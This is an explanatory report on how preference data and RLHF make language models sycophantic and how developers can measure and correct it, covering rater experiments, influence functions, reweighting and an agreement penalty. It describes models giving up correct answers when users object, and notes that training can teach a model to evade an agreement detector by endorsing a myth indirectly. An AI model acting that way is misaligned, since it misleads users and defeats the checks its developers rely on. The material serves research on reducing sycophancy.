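Developers can't assign beliefs to real people the way they can assign a stance to the asker in a prompt. To separate courtesy from self-agreement, researchers can survey outside raters about their beliefs beforehand, then compare four groups. The figures in this invented example show how often raters prefer the answer endorsing the myth.

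| | Asker believes the myth | Asker rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater believes the myth | 75% | 65% |
| Rater rejects it | 35% | 25% |

Courtesy accounts for the 10-point difference between the columns, and the rater's own belief accounts for the 40-point difference between the rows. Researchers can't separate the two effects when people rate answers to their own questions, because the rater's belief and the asker's stance are always the same if the asker is sincere. They would see only the 75% and the 25%.

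Comparing believers who asked the question with believers who didn't would show how much asking adds to validation bias. If both groups choose the endorsing answer 75% of the time, asking adds nothing, and separating the roles helps only by bringing in raters who don't share the belief.

### An experiment that would test separation

Researchers would first survey people about a list of claims, some true and some false. Each participant would write questions about claims they believe and, before seeing any answers, note what they would use the answers for. A model would write two answers of similar length and tone, one agreeing with the claim and one disputing it. The question's author and outsiders would each choose between the same two answers. Li and colleagues used this design when they had social media users and strangers label the emotions in the same posts. Participants could serve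 as authors for their own questions and as outsiders for other people's.

The researchers would combine these two roles with two guidelines and two levels of expertise, making eight combinations. One guideline would use ordinary wording, and the other would give credit for treating the claim correctly. Experts who ask about a false belief they hold in their own field would be the hardest to find, but physicians who prescribe antibiotics for viral infections would qualify. The true claims would show whether a guideline or a group of raters has merely raised the ratings of responses that disagree.

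The number of comparisons depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two win rates p₁ and p₂, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If mistaken askers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time and outsiders 55%, this gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 comparisons per arm. A ten-point difference, 60% against 50%, would need only about 385.

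Training can enlarge a five-point difference in win rate. In the earlier worked example, labels with a 60% win rate would raise the model's agreement rate from 40% to 60%, and labels with a 55% win rate would raise it to 50%.

The figure of 1,530 applies only if every comparison is independent. If each rater judges m items, the researchers must multiply 1,530 by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike one rater's choices are. The table uses an invented ρ of 0.05.

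| Items per rater | Design effect | Comparisons per arm | Raters per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2,219 | 222 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 2,984 | 150 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 5,279 | 106 |

Asking each rater to judge more items soon stops helping. With this ρ, fewer than about 77 raters per arm would not be enough, however many items each one judged. Different raters' choices on the same prompt are also correlated, so the study needs many different prompts. Having the same people serve in both roles would reduce the required numbers somewhat, because each person's stable habits cancel out in the comparison.

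A crossed design uses each comparison to estimate the effects of role, guideline and expertise. Before adjusting for the design effect, about 383 comparisons in each of the eight combinations would be enough to detect a five-point effect of any one factor. Testing whether a guideline helps authors five points more than it helps outsiders would take about four times as many, because that estimate combines the errors of four win rates instead of two.

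A full test of the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues would also require training models on each group's labels. That would take a much larger dataset, which would be worth collecting only if the groups' choices differed.

### Checks on the raters

Working conditions could distort such an experiment. The hypothesis in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* is that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that validate the user immediately and without conditions. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in that state, and it raises their chance of picking the validating answer by δ, then

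observed win rate = usual win rate + fδ

For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 points, the overall rate rises by 3 points, from 50% to 53%. Raters with the same employer, schedule and material may shift together, in which case they would still agree with one another and checking their agreement would not reveal the shift. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same raters would not reveal it either. More labels from these raters would not remove the shift, and would add less information than the same number of labels from independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and ρ within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

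The proposed audit looks for choices that drift during a session, raters who change at the same moment, and larger shifts on distressing topics. The hypothesis loses support if choices stay stable once the auditor accounts for topic, model version and instructions. It is still untested, and most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from rating chat answers. Still, the precautions take little effort. A developer can repeat a few stance-swap pairs at the start and end of sessions, and give authors and outsiders the same hours, pay and mix of topics. Otherwise, the developer could mistake an effect of fatigue for an effect of asking the question.

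Repeated items also show whether a rater has a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they compared the scores each person gave to prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of these pairs differed by more than 30 points.

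Filtering out inconsistent raters can shift a dataset's ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be mechanical, since a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The flipped verdicts were not necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

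Filtering could raise or lower validation bias, so a developer should compute V before and after filtering. Consistency checks also can't detect a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" if the rater applies that standard every time.

### Reweighting the data

A developer can try to correct a biased dataset without collecting new labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend, but did not test, dividing the data by the validity and content of users' claims and by how open users are to disagreement, then reweighting it so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need to be corrected.

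Giving more weight to the claims that need correction could backfire, because it amplifies whatever raters preferred on those claims. In Community Alignment, annotators leaned 7.7 points against responses that agreed with unsupported claims users made about themselves, so extra weight on those claims would train a model to correct users. Chatbot Arena visitors strongly favored responses that agreed with invalid moral claims, so extra weight on those would train a model to flatter users.

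A developer could instead look only at pairs with a false claim and count each one that the correction won w times. If the agreeing answer wins with probability P, its log-odds become

ln(P / (1 − P)) − ln w

If agreeing answers win 59% of the time, a weight w of 1.44 cancels their advantage, and a w of about 2.7 lowers their win rate to 35%. Applying the weight requires knowing which claims are false and which answers endorse them. A grader such as Meta's can make both judgments, but its mistakes would also get the extra weight.

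### Finding individual biased labels

Influence functions offer a way to look for biased labels one at a time. They estimate how a reward model's error on a small, trusted set of comparisons would change if one training comparison counted slightly more:

influence of comparison i = −gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the training error on comparison i with respect to the model's parameters, g is the slope of the error on the trusted set, and H describes the curvature of the overall training error. A high positive value means the label makes the model worse on the trusted set.

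In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 4.17% of the labels to favor the more sycophantic answer. Their trusted set had 171 comparisons in which the better answer was the less sycophantic one, and about 100 would have worked as well. A flipped label had a higher influence than an unflipped one 71% of the time, compared with at most 59% for the other scoring methods they tried.

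That is better than chance but far from reliable. To catch 80% of the planted labels, a developer would also have to flag about half of the untouched ones. That means roughly 7,300 false alarms for 500 correct detections, although some of those false alarms may be labels that were already biased.

The researchers also applied the method to the original labels. Four people, two of them researchers on the study, judged the 100 most suspicious comparisons without seeing the labels. They preferred the answer the original rater had rejected in 55 of these, and in 33 of 100 random comparisons. Min and colleagues call these labels wrong, but the original raters had written the prompts and the new judges had not. Some of the 55 disagreements and many of the 33 may reflect something only the asker knew.

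Flipping the most suspicious labels in the altered dataset and retraining raised the reward model's accuracy on the trusted set from 55.6% to as much as 71.9%. Its accuracy on comparisons where the more sycophantic answer was better fell from 74.0% to 68.0%. Part of the gain on the trusted set is expected, because the researchers used that set to choose which labels to flip. They did not train a chat model, so the effect on a chat model's sycophancy is unknown.

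### When no single label is to blame

Removing bad labels may not be enough, because preference data can make a model more sycophantic without containing any obvious flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers trained it on pairs of answers using direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. After this training, the model abandoned 32% of its correct answers when a user objected, up from 12%.

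In nearly half of the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a tiny one the rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and training on the same pairs with the labels reversed produced one that gave in 0.6% of the time. Yet a search of the whole dataset found only 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, and the model never gave in during any of them. Filtering out up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs had little effect.

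In the idealized theory, only mixed pairs can bias a reward model toward agreement. This result suggests that real training can produce sycophancy without them, perhaps because the chat model picks up other habits of whichever model wrote the winning answers. Outside raters would not prevent this, since they would also prefer the large model's better answers. A developer can check for this by measuring how often the models that wrote the winning and losing answers give in to users. Across 15 training runs, the logarithm of the ratio between those two rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

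The effect of the preference stage depends on the test. Yang and colleagues tested the same stage of OLMo 3 with a series of escalating objections to answers about math and medicine, and found only a small rise, from 60.5% to 63.8%.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Another option is to leave the labels alone and change the reward. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty λ whenever an answer endorses a false premise:

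corrected reward = r − λA

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the asker and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty applies only to prompts with a false premise. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

As before, β is the optimization strength, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. They prove in Theorem 6 that, among models that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty gives the one closest to the result of ordinary training.

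If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers another, the penalty cancels the reward gap. In the earlier example with askers' labels, λ is 1.10, and the agreement rate stays at 40% instead of rising to 86%. When scores vary, the penalty can be much smaller than the average gap. In the earlier example with a few very high-scoring corrections, the average gap is 0.75, but the penalty is 0.11 with β at 0.5 and zero with β at 1.

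The minimal penalty keeps sycophancy at its starting level but doesn't reduce it. Much may remain, since Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was present before preference training. In the example with askers' labels, lowering the agreement rate from 40% to 10% would take a λ of about 2.0. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single λ for all prompts with false premises. Average agreement would then not rise, but agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

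The penalty's main weakness is that it needs reliable detectors of both agreement and false premises. Suppose that λ is 1.10, β is 2, and the system wrongly marks as false the student's claim that a sleepless night will hurt her recall. A model that would have agreed with her 90% of the time then agrees 50% of the time. If the system misses one false premise in five, agreement on the missed prompts still rises to 86%, and the average across all false premises is 49% instead of 40%.

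*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) warns that a reward model with a general bias toward agreement reinforces giving in to an authority as much as accepting good evidence. It proposes building the reward from several components instead, but the developer still needs an accurate measure of whether the evidence supports the user.

Training can also teach a model to evade the detector. If the detector recognizes only explicit agreement, the model can avoid the penalty by supporting the myth indirectly, such as by praising brain exercises without stating the ten percent figure. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this risk and did not test their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward model selected the best of several answers.

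### Correcting labels compared with changing raters

| Approach | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outside raters | New labels, and a note from the asker about purpose | No direct comparison with askers on the same mixed pairs |
| Reweighting | A grader for claims and answers | Proposed but untested |
| Influence functions | About 100 trusted comparisons | Better reward model accuracy on the trusted set; no chat model trained |
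| Agreement penalty | Detectors of agreement and false premises | A proof for idealized training, and one experiment with a similar penalty |

Correcting a dataset is cheaper than collecting new labels. Min and colleagues needed about 11 hours of computing to process 100,000 comparisons. At the 30 pence per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers, getting one outside judgment on each comparison would cost £30,000, and specialists would cost far more. But every correction depends on people deciding which claims are false or which comparisons to trust, and if they share the askers' misconceptions, the correction will preserve those misconceptions.

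A developer with a limited budget could combine the two approaches by sending outsiders only the comparisons with the highest influence. In the test by Min and colleagues, new judges overturned 55% of those labels, compared with 33% of random ones, so the developer would find about 1.7 times as many disputed labels per paid judgment.
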